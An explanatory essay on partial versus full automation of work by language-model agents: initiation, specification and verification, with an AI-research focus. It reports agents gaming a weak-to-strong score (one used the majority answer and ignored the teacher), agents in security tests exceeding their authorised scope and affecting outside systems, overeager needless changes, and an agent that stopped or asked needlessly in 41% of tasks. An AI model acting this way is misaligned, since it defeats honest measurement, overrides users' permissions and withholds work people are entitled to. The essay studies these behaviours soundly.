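# Whether language models can start and check their own work, and how far partial automation is from full automation

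## What are the parts of a task, and when is it fully automated?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. For most of its history, this meant doing physical work or controlling physical equipment. Much of the current discussion is about using language models to automate work done at a computer, such as programming or research. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of writing that produces text one small piece at a time. In an ordinary chat, a person types a message, the model replies, and nothing more happens until the person types again.

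An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, other software runs it, the output goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and contains a rule for when to stop.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects. The center, a research nonprofit, ran each model in a commercial scaffold that programmers already use (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's) and added a tool for operating a desktop. The model receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and receives another screenshot. Each agent had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours and a fixed budget,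 $50 per project by default. A separate critic agent opened the finished files and compared them with the client's brief, and the working agent revised them until the critic passed the work or the money ran out. A score from such a test therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold.

### One fault in a web shop

A task has five parts: deciding that the work should happen and starting it (initiation), saying what would count as done (specification), doing the work (execution), checking whether the result meets its requirements (verification), and agreeing to take the result and use it (acceptance). People rarely do these strictly in order, and one person often does all five without noticing that they are separate.

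Suppose the owner of a small online bicycle parts shop is reading through the weekend's orders and sees three totals that look too low. Nobody asked her to look for this. She remembers that a discount code is running, places an order herself, and finds that the shop applies the discount twice if a customer leaves the payment page and comes back. This is initiation, and most of it was knowing what a normal total looks like. She then decides that the repair must allow only one discount per order, however often the customer goes back, and must not change orders already paid. Her programmer finds and changes the line of code that repeats the calculation. He runs the shop's test suite, a set of small programs that try out its functions and report any failure, and places a few orders by hand. The owner looks at the result and tells him to put it live. After that, any complaint about the change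 comes to her.

Acceptance is a decision that somebody has to answer for, and it may not follow from what verification finds about the result. The owner might accept a repair she knows is imperfect because a sale starts tomorrow, or turn down a correct one because it slows the payment page.

If an agent handles the execution, the owner still notices the three totals and types a two-sentence request. The agent then reads the code, reproduces the fault, edits the line, runs the tests and reports that the job is complete, so the programmer no longer spends an afternoon on it. The agent also does a little of the specification, because it fills gaps in the request, such as whether to allow one discount per order or one per customer. If the owner reads the report and replies that the agent guessed wrong, her reply is an intervention, which means anything a person does between the request and the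 accepted result, including the final approval.

Models now do some of the verification too. OpenAI claims that its model GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then check that its features work. How reliable such a check is depends on where it comes from. The shop's old test suite is an outside check because its result doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the repair. If the agent misunderstands the discount rule and then writes a new test for it, the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the faulty repair will pass.

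Full automation would mean that no person is needed for any part of the task. Software would watch the orders, an agent would identify the low totals as a fault and open the job, and the repair would go live after checks that no person made or read. Even then, the owner may have given a standing instruction, such as to keep the shop working. Initiation here means beginning a piece of work without a request for that piece of work, even if a person set the larger goal. Everything between full automation and the owner doing the whole job unaided on Monday is partial automation.

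### Older scales of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to perform it. This definition applies to a single function, and a job usually contains several. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental paper on control tasks, researchers traditionally assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, and later turned to intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved.

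The best-known set of intermediate levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles that distinguishes ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the human may or may not take. At level 5 it acts if the human approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the human to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always tells the human what it did, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether the job should be done at all.

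The 1978 scale includes initiation at its top level but has no separate level for verification. Its ten levels mostly describe who chooses an action and who may stop it.

A single ladder of automation levels has another weakness, because one system can be high on it in one respect and low in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can then choose a level for each. A shop's software might collect every order and flag the unusual ones by itself but leave every decision to the owner. This model also has no separate function for checking a finished result, arguably because Parasuraman and his colleagues had continuous control in mind, where a pilot or plant operator sees the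 effect of an action in the next set of readings. A finished repair or report produces no such readings, so somebody has to inspect it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the jobs that tend to be left, in which people have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

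### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, presents a newer scale made with language models in mind and for one occupation, AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote it to find a better way to tell how close AI is to doing this research itself. Forecasters usually extend a trend, such as growth in computing power or in the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured in skilled human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Denain, Kwon and Ho object that such trends follow what is easy to measure and miss much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

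Their alternative is a list of tasks. The title refers to the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. The tasks in that database are too broad for the purpose; one is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". The Epoch list has more than sixty narrower tasks from the work of a leading AI company. The authors compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming.

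The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes a group of tasks for monitoring training runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. Every task also has a grade, which is an estimate of how far current AI automates it.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
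|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | "occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups" | The same work in the same way |
| 2 | Assists | "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | Mostly drives, and "reviews everything" |
| 3 | Collaborates | "doing large chunks under close human direction" | Still "makes calls and stitches things together" |
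| 4 | Leads | "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | Supervises, "course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | Autonomous | "end to end" | "little or no human involvement" |

The shop repair with an agent is at about level 4. A person made the request, stood ready to correct the agent's course, and approved the output. Level 4 covers only "most of the task", so to reach level 5 the agent would also have to do the rest of the execution. But most of the difference between the two levels is the person's part, which is largely initiation (asking for the work) and verification (finding out whether it came out right).

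Even level 5 isn't quite full automation, because it allows "little" human involvement rather than none. Its wording also leaves open whether a task that runs "end to end" may begin with a person's request. A long unattended run isn't enough to show full automation either, since a person may have set the task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a run on MirrorCode, a test of software engineering, in which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention at a cost of $2,600, on a task that Epoch AI had set.

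Epoch AI's list also treats choosing the work as a separate task, under Decide. AI could therefore earn a 5 for watching training runs while people still choose which runs to start. A reader couldn't tell from the grade for watching whether people or AI make that choice.

The grades also describe what people do, which isn't always what they need to do. Suppose the shop's owner approves every repair without reading it. The job stays at level 4, although her approval doesn't improve the result. If she stops approving repairs, the job moves to level 5, even though the agent still makes the same mistakes. A change of level may therefore reflect a better model, or only a change in how much people involve themselves.

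The post calls the grading "quite subjective" and suggests that internal benchmarks could improve on it. The grades are the authors' own estimates, and the newsletter carries a notice that posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's. Two careful raters could disagree over whether a task is at level 3 or level 4, since "close human direction" at level 3 shades into supervision at level 4. The list of tasks may also go out of date. For example, the post says that writing a memo with the main findings might disappear as a task if AI systems have other ways of passing results to each other. Even so, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since used the scale to grade its own research work.

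### What an automation rate counts

Grades for single tasks can be combined into an automation rate, which is the share of some set of work that counts as done by AI. Anyone who computes one has to choose which work is in the set, what unit to count, and what passes as success.

An agent's success rate can vary widely depending on which work is counted, how it is measured, and what qualifies as success. Suppose the shop has 100 repairs to make in a year. Ninety are small and would take a programmer 20 minutes each, or 30 hours in all. Ten are large and would take seven hours each, or 70 hours in all. The owner gives the agent only the small ones. It finishes all ninety, but she has to correct 45 of them before she can use them. The agent's success rate is 100% if only the repairs she handed over are counted, and 90% if all the repairs are. Measured by hours of human work across all the repairs,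 the rate is 30%. If only repairs that needed no correction count as successes, it is 45% of all the repairs. If success means that no person took part at any stage, the rate is zero, because the owner wrote every request.

Published rates differ in the same ways. In the freelance test, the Center for AI Safety counts whole commissioned projects and calls one a success when human evaluators judge the AI's files at least as good as a paid professional's. This is a demanding standard for the finished work, but it doesn't measure initiation, because each project comes with a client's brief, and people do the final checking. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work against a different bar, an "employee standard". None of them met it, according to the summary on its *Publications* page for November 2026.

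Many economic studies don't observe finished work. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 major studies of AI's effect on occupations, most of which rate tasks, skills or job advertisements and then combine the ratings into scores for whole occupations. Some measures cover what AI could do and others what people already use it for, and the two can differ widely for the same job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. That may well be right, but it means the company makes all three choices about its own work.

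Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest tracking the fraction of tasks on their list that AI automates. They split a task in two wherever they expect its parts to be automated at very different times, which is sensible for a list but affects the fraction. If AI did 30 of 60 tasks, the fraction would be 50%. Splitting ten of the other 30 in two, with AI still doing neither half, would lower it to 43%, although nobody's work would have changed.

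## Can a language model start useful work without being asked?

The repair in the bicycle shop began because the owner saw three totals that looked too low. For software to take over this part of the job, something has to start an agent without anyone typing a request. A language model can't start itself, because it produces nothing until other software calls it. Every unprompted start therefore has a trigger somewhere in the scaffold, and the trigger may specify a lot about the work or almost nothing.

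The owner might schedule an agent to run at eight o'clock every Monday and list any order priced below the cost of its parts. She might also set it to start when a new email arrives or a software test fails. Nobody has to type a prompt at that point, but she has already chosen when the agent starts and what it does. Computers have run jobs on timers for decades, so we learn very little about the model from a start of this kind.

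An agent has a harder task when it watches the orders with no instruction about totals or discounts and must infer that the owner would want to know about these three. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity similarly, as behaviour that anticipates a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". It distinguishes agents activated by an outside event from agents that look for useful work in a review they start themselves.

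### From watching to acting

Recent personal agents often combine a timer with inference by the model. Nanobot, an open-source assistant, has a "heartbeat", a signal that wakes the agent even if the user has sent nothing. *π-BENCH* (2026), a test of personal assistants, allows such signals to start a session. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse and another product, MineContext, gather changes in the user's context at fixed intervals. The heartbeat or interval only sets when the model runs. The model still has to work out whether anything new calls for action, and often nothing does.

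To start useful work without being asked, an agent needs something to observe, such as mail, chats, files or the screen, from which it can infer a need. If the shop's owner opens the same order three times and then the page of discount codes, she is probably checking a price. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, links more than 700,000 screen actions across 52 apps to 72,511 intentions.

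The agent also has to decide whether to offer help now. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple version of this decision for its comparison agents. The model rates how appropriate an offer of help would be at that moment from 0 to 100, and if the rating is at least 50, it proposes one concrete task. Because some useful work doesn't justify interrupting the user, Oh and colleagues separate the periods when the user is active from "sleep time", when an agent can prepare things in the background without competing for computing power.

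Oh and colleagues list three levels of how far an agent can go: preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, and carrying it out without further confirmation. In the shop, an agent could put the three orders in a file, tell the owner that the discount seems to apply twice, or change the code.

### An early attempt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to train and test this judgement in *Proactive Agent*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. They recorded people's keyboard, mouse, clipboard and browser activity, and used GPT-4o to generate further events in simulated settings. After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent, and silence counts as correct if the user needed no help.

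To score the proposals automatically, Lu and colleagues trained a small model to predict which ones people would accept. Nine language models wrote proposals for each event, and three annotators accepted or rejected each of five selected proposals, or rejected all five if the event called for no help. Lu and colleagues used 1,640 of the resulting entries to train the small model to imitate the majority verdict. On another 120 entries, it agreed with the annotators 91.67% of the time. GPT-4o, without this training, agreed only 50.83% of the time because it approved almost everything, including every offer the annotators thought unnecessary.

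The trained judge, known as a reward model, then scored agents on 233 test events. The best agent was a version of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, that the team had trained on 6,790 events. Its recall (the share of needs it caught) was 100%, but its precision (the share of its proposals that the judge accepted) was only 49.78%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

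This gives 66.47% for the trained agent. Untrained GPT-4o reached 64.60%, with nearly the same pattern of high recall and low precision.

Making the agent more reluctant to offer help improved its choice of offers only slightly and made it miss many more needs. When GPT-4o received the judge's feedback on a draft before making its final proposal, its precision rose from 48.15% to 55.26%, but its recall fell from 98.11% to 56.76%. All of these models are now old, and 233 events is a small test, but later tests have also found that models offer help too often.

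### Predicting when someone wants help

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real work. Volunteers, mostly students, let software take a screenshot every second and note which application was open, producing 28,528 events from more than 500 hours. A moment counts as needing help if the user turned to an AI assistant, and the model has to predict this from the previous five minutes.

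DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model without extra training, correctly judged whether the user needed help 64.4% of the time. Its scores imply that about half of the test moments needed help, and a coin toss would have been right about 50% of the time. Models did worse at predicting what kind of help the user wanted, and none got above 37.1% with a plain instruction and no worked examples.

Some of this weakness may come from a lack of suitable training data. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, on 741 examples from the recordings, and its accuracy at timing rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training it on the same number of synthetic examples raised its accuracy only to 62.1%. People use AI assistants in bursts with long gaps between them, and the synthetic data lacked this pattern.

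However, the test leaves out needs that the user hasn't noticed. The shop's owner would ask an assistant about the discount only after seeing the low totals. An agent that spotted them an hour before she did would get no credit, although this is arguably the most useful thing it could do for her.

Li and colleagues tested a narrower job, with answers that a program can mostly check. The agent reads simulated chats as they arrive in batches and keeps the user's timetable up to date by adding, changing or deleting events. A person has set the general task, but nobody requests the individual changes. Some batches require no changes. The eight models and set-ups made changes in 24.0% to 96.9% of those cases, with GPT-5.1 making them least often, while human participants never made any. GPT-5.1 got the whole timetable right in 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the humans.

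Some mistakes are odd. If a user writes that he is no longer going to an event, a model may remove him from the list of participants but leave the event in his own timetable. Other mistakes happen because the model doesn't think enough about whether to act at all. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason about whether to act before doing so reduced the share of quiet batches in which it made needless changes from over 90% to either 26.5% or 40.8% (the paper's table and text disagree).

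### Why most offers can be useless

Needless offers are a bigger problem than they appear from these percentages, because people don't need help at most moments of the day. Suppose an agent considers 100 moments in the shop owner's day, and she would welcome help at 5 of them. The agent offers help at 80% of those 5 and wrongly offers it at 10% of the other 95. It makes 4 useful offers and 9.5 useless ones, so only about 30% of its offers are useful. It still makes the right decision at 89.5 of the 100 moments, but an agent that never offered help would be right at 95.

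More generally, let *b* be the share of moments that merit help, *r* the share of those that the agent catches, and *f* the share of the other moments at which it wrongly offers help. Then

share of offers that are useful = *br* / (*br* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the result depends heavily on *f*. In the table, only *f* changes; the owner's 5 moments and the 80% catch rate stay the same.

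| Moments needing no help at which the agent offers it anyway | Useful offers | Useless offers | Share of offers that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.95 | 81% |
| 4.2% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 24% | 4 | 22.8 | 15% |
| 52% | 4 | 49.4 | 7% |

GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate in the timetable test was 24%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on ProAgentBench imply a rate of about 52%. This comparison is rough. Tang and colleagues chose moments when people didn't seek help but that resembled the ones when they did, and an agent would probably do better on ordinary moments. People may also want help more than 5% of the time, since AI use made up about a quarter of the events in the students' recordings. But even if 25 of 100 moments merited help, an agent with a 52% false-alarm rate would make 39 useless offers alongside 20 useful ones.

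Whether 30% is good enough depends on how much a useless offer disrupts the owner. An extra line in a morning summary takes only a glance to read, while a pop-up in the middle of a phone call interrupts more. Oh and colleagues gave 30 people a set of scenarios, and they often rejected help that competed with what they were doing. They accepted help that the agent had prepared during sleep time, even when the result needed correction. An agent with poor judgement about timing might therefore still be useful if it saves its proposals for later.

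### Finding requests in a workspace

Agents do much better when somebody has written the need down. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company at Microsoft and gave agents the workspace of one employee at a time: mail, chats, calendar, files and business records. No instruction names a particular task. The agent first works out the employee's role and projects, then searches the workspace for work the employee owes and lists it, citing the message behind each item. It then carries out the listed tasks in separate sessions. A program compares the workspace before and after each session, so an agent gets little credit for merely claiming it sent a report.

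The test has 120 such tasks across 44 employees, and the researchers ran 17 models on it three times each. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 found 94.7%, while the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found 50.3%. Combined scores for finding and completing the tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. The five strongest models lost points mainly while doing the tasks, so starting is no longer the main difficulty for the best models, at least on tasks like these.

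But every one of these tasks has a request somewhere in the workspace. For example, the agent has to notice that a colleague asked for a report by Friday and nobody has sent it. That is useful, because people often forget such requests, but nobody had written to the shop's owner about her low totals. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, PROBE, that is closer to her case, because the agent must search a person's data for a problem that nobody has pointed out. The agent then only has to pick an action to resolve the problem, not carry it out. Neither test shows much about how well an agent chooses among possible aims.

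The combined score also leaves out unwanted work, because the agents only carried out listed tasks that matched real ones. Grok 4.7 came fourth overall, although about 40% of the tasks it listed as open weren't ones the employee owed. Most of these were requests somebody had already answered. Of the 1,663 such false alarms across all models and runs, about 60% were finished requests and 28% were requests addressed to a colleague. In a real office, an agent with permission to act on its whole list might have answered old messages a second time or done a colleague's job without telling her.

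### Tests that begin with a request

*HALO* (2026) notes that agents are now evaluated on identifying unstated needs as well as carrying out explicit requests. In several tests of "proactive" agents, though, the unstated need is still part of a request that somebody made.

*UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that control a person's browser, files and other everyday tools. Its 400 tasks involve real software and live websites, which makes it a demanding test of execution. But each task comes with a user's instruction, and a simulated user comments on the agent's progress, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can start work unasked.

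*π-BENCH* is mostly about specification. It follows five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, through 20 tasks each. A typical task begins with a short, vague request and has several hidden requirements, such as a file format that the user chose in an earlier session. The agent gets credit for each requirement that it meets unprompted or draws out by asking a question. Otherwise, the simulated user eventually supplies the information, and the agent gets no credit for it.

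On this measure, nine models scored between 43.1% and 67.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest. The models ranked differently on a separate score for finished work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest initiative score but met 61.6% of the checks on its finished work, because it could do the tasks reasonably well once the user had explained everything. When the researchers removed earlier related sessions for three of the models, initiative scores fell by 9.5 points on average, while scores for finished work fell by only 2.5. The models were evidently using what they had learned about the user, so an agent that has worked in the shop for a year might need fewer instructions than a new one.

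A model can also take initiative during a conversation. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has finished preparing for an event and mentions that he will load the car after work tomorrow. One reply approves of the plan and tells him to drive safely. Another suggests packing the projector stand and extension cord last, so that he can take them out first. The second reply helps with something he didn't ask about, using a detail he mentioned in passing.

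The benchmark has 624 such test points in 198 dialogues. Models did fairly well early in a conversation, when a single detail implied a need. The best model on these early tests, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 72.9% of the time. After the user signalled that the task was finished, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed only 37.2% of the time, and 14 of the 16 passed less than 20% of the time.

This may partly reflect default behavior rather than ability. Harfi and colleagues found that success after the end of a task was only weakly related to scores on standard ability tests. When they showed a model the scoring criteria before it replied, human raters preferred its replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference. The model could evidently give better replies of this kind than it did by default, and training or instructions might make them more common. Even then,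 it would be replying to a person's message.

### When nobody wanted the initiative

An agent can be right about a need and still do more than the user wants. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants' trust fell sharply after the agent did either more or less than they wanted just once, even though the outcome was correct. Their trust didn't necessarily recover when the agent went back to behaving as they preferred. The shop's owner might react the same way if she found that an agent had changed her payment page overnight, even if the repair was good.

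Automatic scoring may miss when an agent intervenes more or less than the user wants. Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of model and scaffold in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. They compared how well each agent matched the user's preferred level of intervention with the trust score a language model gave it. The trust scores responded only weakly to mismatches and mostly followed how well the agent did the work. A developer who used such scores to train agents could end up rewarding capable agents for overstepping.

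A model that acts outside its assigned scope can also do damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in security evaluations had affected outside organisations' systems. OpenAI described its case in an August incident report, and Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's in July. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

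Agents in such evaluations already have an assignment, so these cases aren't unprompted starts like the Monday check. But an agent that goes beyond its assignment also starts work that nobody requested, which can look much like the initiative that the benchmarks reward. The difference is whether the agent had permission, and most of the tests above barely measure that. Chen and colleagues, for instance, authorised every change in their simulated workspace in advance.

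Developers can make agents ask before they act, but an agent can also ask too often. GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model from Astra, found more of the tasks in the simulated company than any other model but came seventh overall. It stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41.0% of the tasks it began, compared with 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Many of those stops were unnecessary. On three tasks that called for a summary of a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed all three in every run. Each needless question requires someone to intervene, which uses up some of the time the agent saved by finding the work.

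A more selective approach is to set permissions by type of work. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application itself. If the agent keeps making mistakes in the tests, the developer may start reviewing those edits too. Similarly, the shop's owner could let an agent investigate whenever the totals look wrong, but decide herself whether to change the payment page.

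## Can a language model choose which work is worth doing?

An agent allowed to investigate anything in the bicycle shop might soon find twenty things to improve, but the owner has money for only three, so somebody has to choose. The owner might decide that the discount fault matters more than the slow payment page. Her programmer then chooses an approach, such as rewriting the calculation or simply blocking a code after its first use. While he works, he keeps making smaller choices, such as whether to read the order log or run the tests again.

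Researchers also choose a question, an approach to it and, many times a day, a next step. Several groups have measured how well language models make these choices, mainly in AI research, where people call the skill "research taste". *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try.

### The next step in a project

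In June 2026, Anthropic published a test of how Claude models choose the next step in research. It used sessions from January to March in which one of its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models read only the work before that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could also read how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

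Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice at 51% of the 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, beat it at 64%. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so neither figure means that the model chooses better than the company's researchers in general. A proposal doesn't have to be very good to beat a step that led nowhere. The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led, but could only guess what would have followed from the model's. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. In that test, the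 judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

These two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. Let *d* be the share of a researcher's steps that are detours, and suppose that all the others resemble the strong moves. The share of steps at which the model's choice would win is then

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If one step in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if more than 68% of the researcher's steps are detours. This estimate is crude, since many real steps fall between the two groups and the 20% figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview. But a researcher who always took the model's advice would probably be worse off more often than not. It is more promising to ask for a second opinion when the work already seems to be going wrong.

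The improvement over five months is stronger evidence than the 64%, because the selection of moments favoured the older model too. The low score on strong moves suggests that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever another Claude had written.

### An approach to a question with a score

Choosing an approach commits a researcher to much more work than choosing a next step. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested language models' choice of approach on the safety problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

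The problem has a numerical score, the performance gap recovered. If *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *P* is its accuracy after training with the method under test, then

performance gap recovered = (*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

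Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their methods, which recovered 75% of the gap, trained the strong model only on the half of the examples where the weak teacher's labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

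The 97% and 23% results are hard to compare directly because the humans were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. People also chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had.

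The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

The surviving methods gave uneven results on other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, but the second-best made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one simple way of adapting it, so a better version might still work. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

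### An approach to a question without one

Most research questions don't come with a number to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising method, and later reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for computing and full access to the web.

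One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, even though nobody yet knows the correct answers.

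The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to work around a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its main choices hard to justify. The agent seemed to have picked five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without any principle. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make the method's control over traits look better than it was. He also couldn't see what advantage the method had over existing ones.

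Viet Nguyen objected most strongly to the alarm paper's conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work, which the agent had drawn from the failure of the few it tested. He also thought the alarm the paper recommended instead largely repeated earlier work.

The agents' main problem was that they gave up too easily on their first ideas, which both reviewers said were similar to their own early approaches. The agents often dropped an idea after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the alarm project, it discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

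Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, even though it was more lenient than the human experts. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A human researcher with the same reviews and several days left might have started over.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. That agent used more realistic data, but its experiments were also too small and it made no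 new contribution.

### Choosing the question

People supplied the question in both of those experiments, but Zhong and colleagues left more of the choice to the models. They gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had the agents write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

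Human papers rarely share ideas, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among them as the standard for the agents' overlap with human papers. The agents averaged only 18% of that level. They matched the human papers much more closely on topics than on what to do about them. In one area, agents that could read each other's proposals covered most of the topics and methods that people did, but only about half of the human pairings of topic and method. They almost never arrived at the same research plan as people.

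A proposal that nobody published might still be good, so eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, they gave the agents' proposals 50 and the human papers 71. The gap was wider for proposals with no human counterpart, so the reviewers didn't seem to think the agents had found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

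This comparison favours the humans, because ideas that fail often never become papers. The reviewers guessed that an AI had written 86% of the proposals, so they weren't entirely blind in practice. A model can also match human choices without choosing well. Llama 4 Scout, an old model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

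*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested some of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a smaller version of this choice. Each agent read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments inspired by it, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three models judged the results.

The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. An agent's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank all five in roughly the same order.

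Kanke had no human researchers to compare the agents with, and the agents knew that all five experiments would run whatever their ranking. They might choose more carefully if they had a limited budget. For now, companies seem to leave such decisions to people. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. OpenAI, which announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, says that people still set its research priorities.

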